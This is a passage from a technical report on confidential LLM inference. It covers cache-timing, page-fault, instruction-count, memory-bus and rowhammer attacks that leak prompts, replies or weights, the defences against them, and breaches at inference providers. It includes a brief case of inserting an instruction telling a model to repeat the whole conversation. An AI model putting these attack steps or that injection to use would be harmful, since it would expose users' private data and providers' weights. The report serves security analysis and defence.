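A timing difference like the one at Fireworks would occur by chance about four times in 10¹⁵. At OpenAI, timing differences never met Fahey's strict threshold, even within one account, where caching certainly took place, so failing to find a timing difference is poor evidence that a provider keeps its customers' caches separate.

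Fahey didn't need to time responses from Groq and OpenAI, because both return a field that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. That field is an ordinary output, so it belongs in O even under a threat model that excludes side channels. A provider that promised isolation could not use the exclusion to excuse this leak.

Fahey's tests show that accounts share a cache, but not that an attacker can read a particular prompt. An attacker has to get that one prompt right and can't average over 250 random prompts as an auditor can.

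Gu and colleagues also used caching to learn about a model's architecture. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, the results for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the server can reuse the results for an opening whatever text follows it. If the results also depended on later tokens, as they do in some other models, a different ending would change the results for the opening too. Timing OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, gave evidence that it was decoder-only. OpenAI had not made this public.

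#### Another program on the same machine

A program that shares a processor with the runtime can observe more than a customer can. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack on the last step of text generation, in which the runtime looks up each token's text in a table. Each entry has its own place in memory, so the part of the processor's cache that the lookup affects depends on the token. The attacker's program detects that the runtime has called the lookup function, then measures which of its own cached data the lookup pushed out. Several tokens can affect the same part of the cache, so the attacker has to infer the right one from context.

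This attack doesn't rely on a shared prefix cache or a particular kind of model, since every runtime must turn tokens back into text. But the attacker needs a program running on the same processor, which an ordinary chatbot customer doesn't have.

### The owner of the machine

The provider in the two-customer example can read the clinic's notes without a side channel. A trusted execution environment is supposed to prevent this, so side channels matter most to customers who rely on one.

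The owner can learn something about the input from timing alone. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) recorded how long each GPU kernel took while an image classifier ran. A second model used these times to distinguish two classes of images with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell with more classes but stayed above chance.

Memory accesses reveal far more. In Intel's TDX, the host manages the protected virtual machine's memory but can't read it. The host can temporarily block a page (4,096 bytes). If the virtual machine tries to use that page, it stops with a page fault, and the host learns which page it needed.

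Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used page faults to reconstruct prompts and replies from inside TDX. They attacked a modified version of PowerInfer, a runtime that saves work on ordinary processors by skipping inactive neurons. A neuron is one of the small units in a layer, and each token activates only some of them. The runtime reads some weights only for active neurons, and in most of the tested models these weights fill two pages per neuron. The attack works as follows:

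1. While the model loads, the host watches which parts of the disk the virtual machine reads and which memory pages it uses next. This tells the host where each neuron's weights are.
2. During a request, the host blocks the pages of about 100 selected neurons in the first layer. The page faults give it a pattern of 100 yes-or-no answers for every token.
3. Later, the attacker runs a copy of the same model and ranks the possible tokens by how likely each is to come next. The first one that produces the observed pattern becomes the attacker's guess.

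In theory, 15 yes-or-no answers could distinguish all 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabulary tested, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. In practice, different tokens often produce the same pattern, so the attack needs more than 15 neurons, as well as the ranking. With 100 neurons, the reconstructed text scored above 0.95 for all five models and all five datasets on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 1 means identical. The attack slowed the runtime by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, so a customer might not notice.

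With fewer neurons, the mistakes tend to look plausible. In an example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". An attacker who read the clinic's notes this way might learn the diagnosis but get a date wrong.

The attacker must have the original model's weights, though reconstruction still worked when the model had a private fine-tuned addition. The attack also requires a runtime that skips inactive neurons on the CPU, which many servers don't do. When Jo and colleagues assumed that the GPU handled the more active half of the neurons, the score remained high for most models but fell to 0.03 for one.

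A prompt can leak even when the model runs on a protected GPU, because the tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens, still runs on the CPU. *OTRO* (2026) reports that a host can recover a prompt exactly if it sees which table entries the tokenizer looks up. Jo and colleagues cite another attack, TDXRay, that recovers prompts and replies from such lookups without the model's weights.

#### Weights from an activation function

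Memory accesses can also expose weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from a small network inside SGX, the kind of enclave that secureTF uses. secureTF's threat model excludes memory-access patterns, so its guarantee does not cover this attack.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum to an activation function. In the main test, this function was the exponential. The enclave's code for it returns early if the input is above about 88.72, because the result would be too large to store, or below about −103.97, because it would be too close to zero. The early returns take 17 and 18 instructions, fewer than a full calculation.

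The enclave's owner can interrupt the program after every instruction and count them, and so learns which case occurred. For a neuron with one input i, an unknown weight w and an unknown bias b, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker sends a large input and sees an early return.
2. The attacker halves the search range again and again until the exact switching point is clear, say i = 43.861. This gives 43.861w + b = 88.722.
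3. The attacker finds the switching point at the other end, say i = −52.486. This gives −52.486w + b = −103.972.
4. Subtracting the equations gives 96.347w = 192.694, so w is 2 and b is 1.

The attacker needs both switching points. If every equation used 88.722, a weight of 0 and a bias of 88.722 would satisfy them all, and the attacker couldn't tell this false solution from the true one.

The tested layer had 100 neurons with 11 inputs each, so it had 1,200 unknown numbers. With 20 search steps per number, or about 24,000 requests plus some preparation, the average error was below 1 percent. Individual errors could be much larger, probably because very small weights are hard to measure this way. With 55 steps per number, the average error fell to about 0.04 percent.

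This attack falls far short of stealing a chatbot's weights. The attacker must send arbitrary numbers to the first layer, but chatbot customers normally send text. Rescaling the inputs could block the fast search. Spielman and colleagues also recovered only partial information about deeper layers.

The survey of ML libraries also shows that compiler settings can determine whether the same source code leaks. ReLU, another activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. With one optimisation setting, the compiler produced code without branches, and this attack couldn't distinguish positive from negative inputs. The number of instructions depended on the input's sign when optimisation was off.

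PyTorch's softmax has a similar weakness. It avoids the leak only if the processor reports support for certain vector instructions. Inside SGX, the program usually has to get this information from the untrusted host, which could falsely report that the instructions are unsupported and so make the program use the leaky version.

### A person with physical access

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that starts at the memory modules. They built an interposer, which sits between a memory module and the server and records everything that passes between them. Theirs cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) covered the attack in October, a few weeks after two other attacks.

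Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so when encrypted data repeat, an observer can tell that the original data repeated. Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key from an enclave that signs attestations. The enclave handles the secret key in small groups of bits. Suppose each group has four bits:

1. The attacker controls the operating system and places the enclave's data on the memory module with the interposer. The attacker also keeps clearing the processor's cache, so that the data have to travel to and from memory.
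2. To prepare a signature, the enclave fills a table with 16 values, one for each pattern of four bits. The attacker records the encrypted form of each.
3. The enclave goes through the key and, for each group of four bits, fetches the matching value.
4. The attacker recognises the encrypted form of that value and learns four more bits of the key.

Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to recover the key that authorises the keys used to sign SGX and TDX attestations. The key came from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign any report they liked from a machine with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and passed the check for confidential GPU computing while running the work outside any TEE.

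A leak that lets an attacker forge a report can destroy integrity. The forged report could name the code the clinic expects while different code reads the clinic's notes and writes the answers. EVOLVE, which excludes physical attacks, would not help, because the attacker could set all four of its flags to 1 in the forged report.

Intel and AMD also treat such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its existing processors. A customer who trusts the operator to guard the building may accept this, but it is a serious problem for someone who chose a TEE to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator has physical access.

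Attackers can sometimes obtain such a secret without physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how flaws in AMD's EPYC Milan processors let software extract the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. These flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities, not side channels, but they pose the same threat of forgery.

Electromagnetic emissions reveal information about the model's work more directly. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering generated tokens from the emissions of a CPU running llama.cpp. The signal came from the step that computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper also reports inferring part of the meaning of users' prompts. The target was a small local device, which is easier to approach than a server in a guarded building.

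Weights are a harder target for physical attacks. *Kraken* (2026) examines how weights leak through a GPU's emissions and gives a first proof of concept that a language model on an RTX 4090 leaks a signal even at a distance from the chip. This falls short of extracting the model, which may have billions of weights, though an attacker may not need all of them. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by measuring power consumption is harder than people think.

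### Faults are not leaks

Threat models often exclude hardware faults together with side channels, but a fault changes the computation, for example by flipping a bit in memory, while a leak only adds information to O. Faults break the assumption that the hardware works as documented. Adding every possible measurement to O would not cover them, because the program that runs is no longer the one in the definition.

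A single flipped bit can badly damage a model. A common 16-bit format stores a weight of 0.5 with an exponent of 01110. Flipping the exponent's first bit gives 11110 and changes the weight to 32,768. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first rowhammer attack on the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA GPUs, which reduced the accuracy of ML models by up to 80 percent without revealing any secrets.

Later attacks took over the whole computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. In GDDRHammer, flipped bits on a GPU give the attacker access to all of the CPU's memory. It works only if the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2026), it corrupts the tables that control access to the GPU's memory, then exploits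 bugs in NVIDIA's driver, which lets an ordinary program gain full control of the host.

NVIDIA had advised worried owners to turn on error correction, which detects and repairs some flipped bits. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that defeats that protection. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack worked on four workstation cards and again gave an ordinary program full control. These cards use different memory from the H100 and H200 GPUs common in data centres, so the result doesn't show that those GPUs are vulnerable.

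An attacker with full control of an unprotected host can read the clinic's notes and the provider's weights directly, without a side channel. The fault then breaks confidentiality as well as integrity.

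## Why leave side channels out of the base runtime, and can another layer stop them?

The main argument for leaving side channels out of the base runtime is that a guarantee about leaks has to be worked out again for each chip, and often for each compiler version, while a guarantee about what the runtime computes can hold on every processor that behaves as its manual specifies. The main argument against is that some of the leaks most useful to an attacker come from the runtime's own design, so a later layer can only hide them or switch them off.

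### Constant-time code and the compiler

Cryptographers have the longest experience with timing leaks. Their usual defence is constant-time code, in which a secret never decides which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads. Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An ordinary `if` could reveal the bit through its timing. The programmer instead builds a mask m, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and computes

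(x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m)

The processor now executes the same instructions in both cases.

Languages such as C and Rust define what an expression returns but not how long it takes to evaluate, so a correct compiler may turn branch-free code back into an `if`.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers do this. They compiled eight well-known cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at seven optimisation levels and for six types of processor. They ran each program with different secret keys and compared the instructions it executed and the addresses it used. Of 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5 percent) contained a branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4 percent) contained a memory access that did. One of the affected libraries was HACL\*, whose source code had been formally proven free of such leaks. LLVM had recognised the mask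 as a choice between two values, and when compiling for RISC-V it turned the choice into a branch.

These percentages don't give the risk for a typical server, because the study included many unusual combinations of compiler and chip. The common x86-64 and 64-bit ARM processors had fewer problems. But eight runs per test could easily miss a rare leak, and turning optimisation off didn't remove every problem. Another study, *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, found evidence that the libraries BearSSL and libsodium meet their constant-time guarantees. Schneider and colleagues found leaks in some builds of both, so a clean result for one build is weak evidence that another is safe.

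Developers can repair some of this damage. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced most of the leaks to a small set of optimisation steps. In their tests, turning these steps off with compiler flags removed every leak the compilers had added to constant-time code, with little loss of speed. A future compiler could add a new step that causes the same problem. *obliv-clang* (2026) describes a compiler that checks its own output and recompiles without optimisation if the check fails.

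A more direct solution would be a command that tells the compiler to leave a choice alone. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes one that LLVM would have to follow at every stage of compilation. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) shows that the change was still awaiting acceptance in late May. In a run of about 88,000 tests, only the test for the new command failed.

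Even a perfectly compiled program can leak secrets through the timing of the chip it runs on. *DALC-CT* (2026) recommends checking that the compiled program executes the same instructions whatever the secret is. This catches branches that the compiler added, but it misses differences in how long a single instruction takes, and some processors finish a multiplication early when the numbers are small. *FreeSBee* (2026) suggests that a compiler could replace such instructions if it had a specification of how long each one takes. For NVIDIA's GPUs, outsiders don't even have a full definition of what each instruction does.

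Processors also guess which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before they know the result. A wrong guess can let a program run past a bounds check and read secret data, even if the programmer followed every constant-time rule. *VellSSLH* (2026) presents a compiler extension that adds protection only where a wrong guess could expose a secret. The programmer must label each input as public or secret. Geimer and Maurice point out that GCC and LLVM have no such labels.

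### The same division in verified cryptography

Two cryptography verification projects from 2026 leave side-channel leaks to testing instead of including them in their proofs. Cryptography is probably the field best suited to such proofs, because its programs are small and leaks are a central concern.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, totalling 16,700 lines of Rust. They proved that this code computes what the cryptographic standards require and never stops with a run-time error. As with the library that the Beneficial AI Foundation verifies, users have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

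Programmers wrote the code in constant-time style, but Ho and colleagues did not prove that it resists side-channel leaks. SymCrypt's developers test the compiled binaries with fuzzing and symbolic execution, which explores many paths through a program at once. Ho and colleagues call this "informal protection" against known leaks on x86-64 processors. The correctness proofs also cover ARM, but there is less evidence that the code resists leaks there.

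The AI-written security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* uses SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proofs. The paper describes the software's constant-time behaviour as "validated, not proven". Two tools checked it. TIMECOP marks secret data and reports any branch or address that depends on it, while dudect times the program on two groups of inputs and looks for a statistical difference. The agents' code had to pass these tests before it counted as finished, because the proof system would not have detected a leak. The tests cover AES and several other algorithms, but the project lists none for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that also handles a secret key. The project also trusts GCC to compile the code correctly.

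Because of this division, the theorem about the program's results still holds when a new chip turns out to leak, and the developers only have to repeat the leakage tests. If an ML runtime combined the two claims into one guarantee, each new leak would invalidate all of it. The division doesn't mislead customers, provided that the exclusion is stated next to the theorem and they see both.

### Leaks that are part of the design

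The comparison with cryptography is limited. A secret-dependent branch in a cryptographic library is a mistake, but a language-model server saves work by using several techniques that make its running time depend on private text.

Prefix caching is the simplest case. If a prompt has n tokens and the server already holds results for the first h of them, the time to the first token of the reply is roughly

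T = a + b · (n − h)

where a is a fixed delay and b is the time to process one token. On a shared cache, h depends on what other customers have sent. A later layer can delay the reply so that T no longer reveals h, or it can make h depend only on the customer's own prompts. Either way, some customers lose time that the cache would have saved.

Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead, has a similar effect because predictable text comes in larger groups. Mixture-of-experts models read only the weights of the experts chosen for each token, so an observer who sees which weights the chip reads should learn something about the token. Streaming reveals the length of the reply, even if every message is the same size.

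Even a perfect constant-time compiler would not fix any of these leaks. They therefore result from the base's own design, and someone who calls them "out of scope for the base" can't reasonably blame the hardware. The provider could turn off the features that cause them, but would then need more accelerators to serve the same number of customers.

### Uniform computation

An input-oblivious program accesses memory in the same pattern regardless of its input. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) surveyed early attempts to run ML this way in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*. General programs converted by the tool Raccoon needed 21.8 times the computing resources on average. Designs specific to ML had much lower overhead. One added 0.02 percent to the training of an image network, and another, Privado, added 17.18 percent on average.

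The ML designs added little overhead because matrix multiplication already reads the same addresses whatever the numbers are, so the developers had to change only a few steps, such as ReLU. Those figures predate large language models, which have more steps that depend on the input. For example, a model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. With 50,000 possible tokens and 8 KB per list, hiding the choice by reading the whole table takes about 400 MB of reads instead of 8 KB. A modern data-centre GPU can do that in roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so hiding this step is practical.

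Hiding the choice of experts would take much more computation. If a model uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, running all 128 would multiply the expert computation by 16 and defeat the purpose of running only a few.

### Padding and fixed-rate replies

Someone watching the network sees only the size and timing of encrypted messages, so the server can defend against eavesdropping by changing them. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested three ways to hide how many tokens speculative decoding produces at each step. The attacker had to identify which of 50 known questions a customer had asked, so random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time.

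- Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack to guessing. It made the text content of the messages 230 times as large.
- Adding a random amount of up to 48 bytes made the content 5 to 8 times as large. For two of the designs tested, accuracy fell close to 2 percent. For REST, which drafts text from a store of earlier conversations, it fell from 100 percent to 27 or 34 percent, depending on the set of questions.
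- Sending tokens together after every 20 steps reduced accuracy against REST only to 52 percent, and customers saw the text arrive in bursts.

Text is so small that even a 230-fold increase adds little data to each reply. A reply in 500 messages would grow from about 2 KB to about 500 KB, less than many photographs. That is a small burden for most customers, but a provider would have to send the extra data millions of times a day.

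Random padding, sending tokens in groups of five, and adding fake messages each lowered the score of McDonald and Bar Or's topic classifier by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, from about 98 percent. Fake messages can work much better in larger numbers. *NetEcho* (2025) reports a simulation on legal topics in which an attacker identified the topic about 94 percent of the time when the server added 20 percent more messages. This fell to 24 percent with 50 percent more messages and to 12 percent with twice the original traffic.

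A fixed rate removes the pattern altogether. The server sends message number i at the time

tᵢ = t₀ + i · Δ

whether or not a token is ready. All messages have the same size, and the server sends a dummy if it has nothing to say. Suppose Δ is 50 milliseconds and every reply lasts exactly 60 seconds. Each reply then takes 1,200 messages, or about 1.2 MB at 1,024 bytes each. The customer can read the text as it arrives and ignore the dummies at the end. Replies that need more than a minute would have to continue in another block of the same length, which reveals a little about their size.

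This would protect the clinic from someone on its Wi-Fi, but not from the stranger, who can decrypt their own replies and tell the dummies from the real tokens. The stranger can also see to within 50 milliseconds when the first token was ready, which is often enough to recognise a cache hit.

### Separate caches and delayed replies

Giving each customer a separate cache stops this comparison but delays responses by an amount that depends on how much text customers have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that separate caches raised the time to the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Mirage* reports a rise of 44 to 46 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

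Chu and colleagues' measurements of cache reuse help explain the spread. In a set of conversations with several turns, 31 percent of cached results were reusable within one user's requests and 9 percent across users, so giving each user a separate cache would keep most of the reuse. In another dataset, the figures were 0 and 63 percent, so separate caches would eliminate all the reuse. The clinic's staff, who send the same form all day, could share one cache and would probably notice little difference.

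Chu and colleagues try to recover the lost speed by sharing only harmless text. Their system, SafeKV, treats every new cache entry as private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it. SafeKV reduced the extra delay by up to 40.58 percent compared with full separation. But if the check misclassifies a patient's details as harmless, the stranger can test for them as before.

*Mirage* describes a layer that keeps the shared cache and changes only when replies leave the server:

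1. A counter records how many different continuations customers try after the same sensitive opening. The count falls over time.
2. When the count passes a limit, a gateway in front of the runtime picks a delay typical of recent requests that missed the cache.
3. The gateway holds back the whole reply by a constant amount, so that a hit looks like a miss. The GPU moves on to other requests in the meantime.

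The design relies on the attacker having to try many guesses, which an ordinary user rarely does. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, a normal first request took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without the defence. During an attack, requests with the same opening took 418 milliseconds. Delaying every sensitive request would have made everyone wait 417 milliseconds. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the defence cut the success rate of the most successful timing attack from 92.4 percent to 0.2 percent.

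The stranger's guesses can trigger the delay and slow down the clinic's own requests. The first few guesses also go through without protection. *Mirage* proves a limit on what later guesses reveal, but the limit depends on an estimated number. The researchers' best classifier could still tell delayed hits from real misses slightly better than chance, which they translate into at most 0.06 bits per guess. A better classifier would raise that number. The design does not address leaks through the number of tokens or through the hardware.

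### Exclusive chips and isolated buildings

When a customer rents a whole accelerator, no other customer's programs run on it. Graphcore's design gives each job this kind of exclusive use. Duy and colleagues list this as the only ready defence against leaks between programs that share a GPU, and note that safe sharing would need hardware changes. The cost depends on how much the customer uses the chip. A clinic that keeps a chip busy 10 percent of the time pays for ten times the computing it uses, and also loses the savings from batching its requests with those of other customers. The machine's owner can still observe the chip from outside.

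Owners of very valuable models may want to isolate the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that protect trained models against the most capable states. The design divides the site into parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between the parts. RAND considers the technology ready, but the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. It recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

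A data diode stops an intruder from using an incoming link to send weights out. A service that answers questions still needs an outgoing link, and the size and timing of its replies could carry information unless the server pads them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of a data centre to remove timing signals and signals hidden in the physical form of a transmission.

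Radio waves, vibrations and power lines can bypass such a gateway. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates the cost of blocking them. It imagines an AI treaty under which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may cheat. The defence relies on a standard limit from information theory:

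C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum number of bits per second that a channel can carry, B is its bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Metal enclosures and filters reduce S, and jammers increase N. Limiting a channel with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

MIRI estimates that the parts for enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and assumes a design that allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second. That limit is reasonable for weights, since a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. The same limit would be useless for the clinic, because a page of 3,000 characters would leak in about five seconds. The plan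 also assumes that a cheat loses once caught, but someone who steals patient notes may not care about being discovered afterwards.

### What the base runtime has to expose

These defences answer different attackers, so a provider has to choose them according to who might be watching.

| Defence | Attacker it answers | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code, tested after compilation | Other programs on the machine; partly the owner | Some speed; new tests for each compiler and chip | Caching, streaming and speculation by the processor |
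| Input-oblivious operations | Owner or neighbour who sees memory accesses | Small for matrix arithmetic; large for expert routing | Length of prompts and replies; power and radio signals |
| Padded messages at a fixed rate | Someone on the network | About 1 MB per minute of reply in the example above | What customers learn from their own replies |
| Separate caches | Fellow customers | 2 to 46 percent longer wait for the first token in the tests | Leaks through shared batches and shared hardware |
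| Delays under attack | Fellow customers | Slower replies while someone is probing | First few guesses; token counts |
| Exclusive accelerator | Fellow customers and other programs on the chip | Unused capacity | The network and the owner |
| Isolated facility | Outside intruders, including states | Special building, few connections, fixed software | Information in permitted replies; the operator |

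A layer around the runtime can deal with observers who see only what leaves it, such as the stranger or someone on the network. It can't hide memory accesses from the machine's owner, who watches from below. That protection has to be in the runtime's own operations or in the hardware. A base runtime that excludes side channels should therefore at least offer the following:

- Labels for secrets. The compiler and the test tools need to know that prompts and weights are secret, while array sizes, for example, may be public.
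- Switches for each customer. An outer layer must be able to separate caches, turn off speculative decoding and keep one customer's requests out of another's batch.
- Control over release. The runtime should pass finished tokens to a gateway, which decides when they leave and how large the messages are.
- Private measurements. The gateway needs to know when each token was ready and whether the cache helped. Customers shouldn't receive the same information, since a field that reports cached tokens makes any delay pointless.
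- The exact binaries. Leakage tests on one build may not apply to another, so testers need the compiled kernels that the server will run, including those it compiles later for new batch sizes.

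## What can a deployed AI system truthfully claim?

Few customers see a runtime's compiled kernels or its leakage tests. A clinic, for example, sees a sentence on the provider's website, perhaps "our inference is private and formally verified". That sentence states a conclusion but omits the assumptions it depends on, so the clinic can't tell whether it is true or even what would make it false.

### Three public claims

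NVIDIA makes one of the clearer claims, about the TEE in its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people with privileged access to the infrastructure, such as host administrators and data-centre staff, shouldn't be able to use the platform's normal controls to read "model weights, model keys, or decrypted runtime memory". NVIDIA then lists what the technology does not protect against:

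- a malicious guest image (the software inside the protected virtual machine) from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside that machine
- an application that logs prompts and replies
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels and physical attacks
- denial of service, since the operator can still switch the machine off

Physical attacks have continued since TEE.fail. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one that also uses a device on the memory bus, but to feed the processor stale encrypted data.

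NVIDIA divides trust among seven parties. For example, the platform operator is responsible for availability but must not have the keys, while the application developer is responsible for access rules and logging. This division works well if the parties are separate, as when a bank runs another company's model behind its own gateway. On the two-customer server, one company owns the model, writes the application and operates the machine. The clinic mainly worries about that company, but NVIDIA's claim does not cover a malicious image or an application that logs prompts.

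To check each other, the parties agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, usually without reading each other's source. NVIDIA says demanding deployments may still need source review or reproducible builds. Outsiders have more trouble checking the GPU itself. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to infer much of how it works from patents, open-source drivers and observed traffic. They found that the CPU and GPU encrypt the commands they exchange but not the details of the message queue, which the host can find by scanning memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. They consider the technology a major step forward that protects "bulk data, but not always the context around it".

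Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide, not a description of a product. It defines a confidential inference system as one that "protects the confidentiality of user data" and/or of the model. The "and/or" matters to the clinic because a service that decrypts prompts before they reach the TEE still fits the definition, even though it protects only the model.

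The guide assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, and each party treats the others as potential attackers. It covers only inference, so an insecure backup of the weights is out of scope. It also excludes the links between accelerators, although large models run on many accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss cache side channels and physical attacks as "systemic risks". They note that a threat model may exclude some of these risks, but don't specify which.

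Who can check such a system depends on who can read its code. If the model owner and the cloud company share the source privately, they can audit each other, but the clinic has to trust them both. If the source is open, the clinic or an auditor it hires can read it too, and a reproducible build lets them compare the source with the running binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the customer's ability to audit as beneficial but optional.

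Venice, a chat service that resells access to models on other companies' machines, advertises end-to-end encryption. Miller (a volunteer auditor of such services) describes a flaw in it in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). It concerns the reply:

1. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only code in the TEE can read it.
2. It also sends a key with which the TEE should encrypt the answer. This key travels outside the encryption.
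3. Venice's server sits in between and rewrites that part of every request.
4. An insider, or an intruder on Venice's server, could substitute a different key. The TEE would then encrypt the answer for that person.

KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, added that someone in this position could read the whole conversation by inserting an instruction to repeat everything so far. The claim therefore depends on the extra assumption that nobody at Venice or inside its servers tampers with the key, which end-to-end encryption is supposed to make unnecessary. The code was public, so anyone could have checked it, but the problem went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own.

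### What attestation adds

An attestation shows which code a machine has loaded. It doesn't show that the code is safe. For a customer to rely on a TEE, three things have to be true:

- The binary b handles private data properly on every input.
- The machine that holds the encryption key k is running b, and the hardware has signed a report that links the two.
- The customer's software checks the report, rejects any other binary, and encrypts prompts and replies so that no one else can read them.

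In short:

safe(b) ∧ runs(k, b) ∧ client uses only k ⇒ b's guarantee applies to the request

Attestation supplies the middle condition. The key substitution at Venice breaks the last one, and two incidents in November broke the others.

At NEAR AI, the code was unsafe. Miller traces the break-in to an SGLang route for updating a model's weights, which turns the data it receives into running code. SGLang's developers intended operators to protect this route with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy then let an outside request through. NEAR AI acknowledged that the intruder could have observed requests in confidential mode. An attestation listing this version of SGLang and this configuration would have remained accurate during the break-in.

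Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but Miller reports that its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed a way in through a system outside the TEE, and used Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack. According to the computer scientist Daniel Kang, the attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed. Both accounts can be true, because the hardware can work as designed while the server bypasses its protections.

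Weak checks on the customer's side are also common. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the customer's verification succeeded even though the system was running the wrong model. In others, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the attested CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

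A cryptographic proof can address the wrong-model problem more directly than an attestation, because it is evidence about the computation itself rather than the loaded code. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which a provider first commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response. The method uses zkSNARKs, short proofs that can keep some of their inputs secret. Neither a proof nor an attestation shows what else happened to the prompt, so a provider could return a valid proof with every response and still keep a copy of every prompt.

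### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep prompts and replies after answering. Kang lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Fireworks AI and MiniMax among the companies that offer it.

A strict definition resembles non-interference, with the provider's storage in place of an observer. Let M(x) be everything that remains on the provider's systems after it answers request x, and let D(x) be what it openly keeps, such as a token count for the bill. Then for every two requests x and x′,

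D(x) = D(x′) ⇒ M(x) = M(x′)

vLLM's default settings would violate this for a while, because finished requests leave their contents in the KV cache until the runtime needs the space. A provider could reasonably decide that a short-lived cache isn't retention, but the claim should then give a time limit.

The definition also covers only the provider's own systems. If an intruder copies the clinic's notes as they arrive, M(x) may still contain nothing, in which case the provider has kept its promise even though the notes were stolen.

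#### Two million prompts with bait

In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence of both kinds of failure. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how HD Moore's team put canary tokens into about two million prompts. A canary token is a unique piece of bait, such as a password for an empty account. If somebody uses it, the researchers know which prompt that person has read.

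The team found breaches at three providers. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them, and the earliest went back to mid-July. The Chinese-language summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) says that at one provider the thieves took every request the team sent during several short periods, and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the explanation that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

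Canaries can prove that someone read a prompt, but silence proves little. Suppose a thief copies m prompts and tries a fraction u of the bait. If each piece of bait has the same independent chance of being tried, the chance that the theft goes unnoticed is

(1 − u)ᵐ

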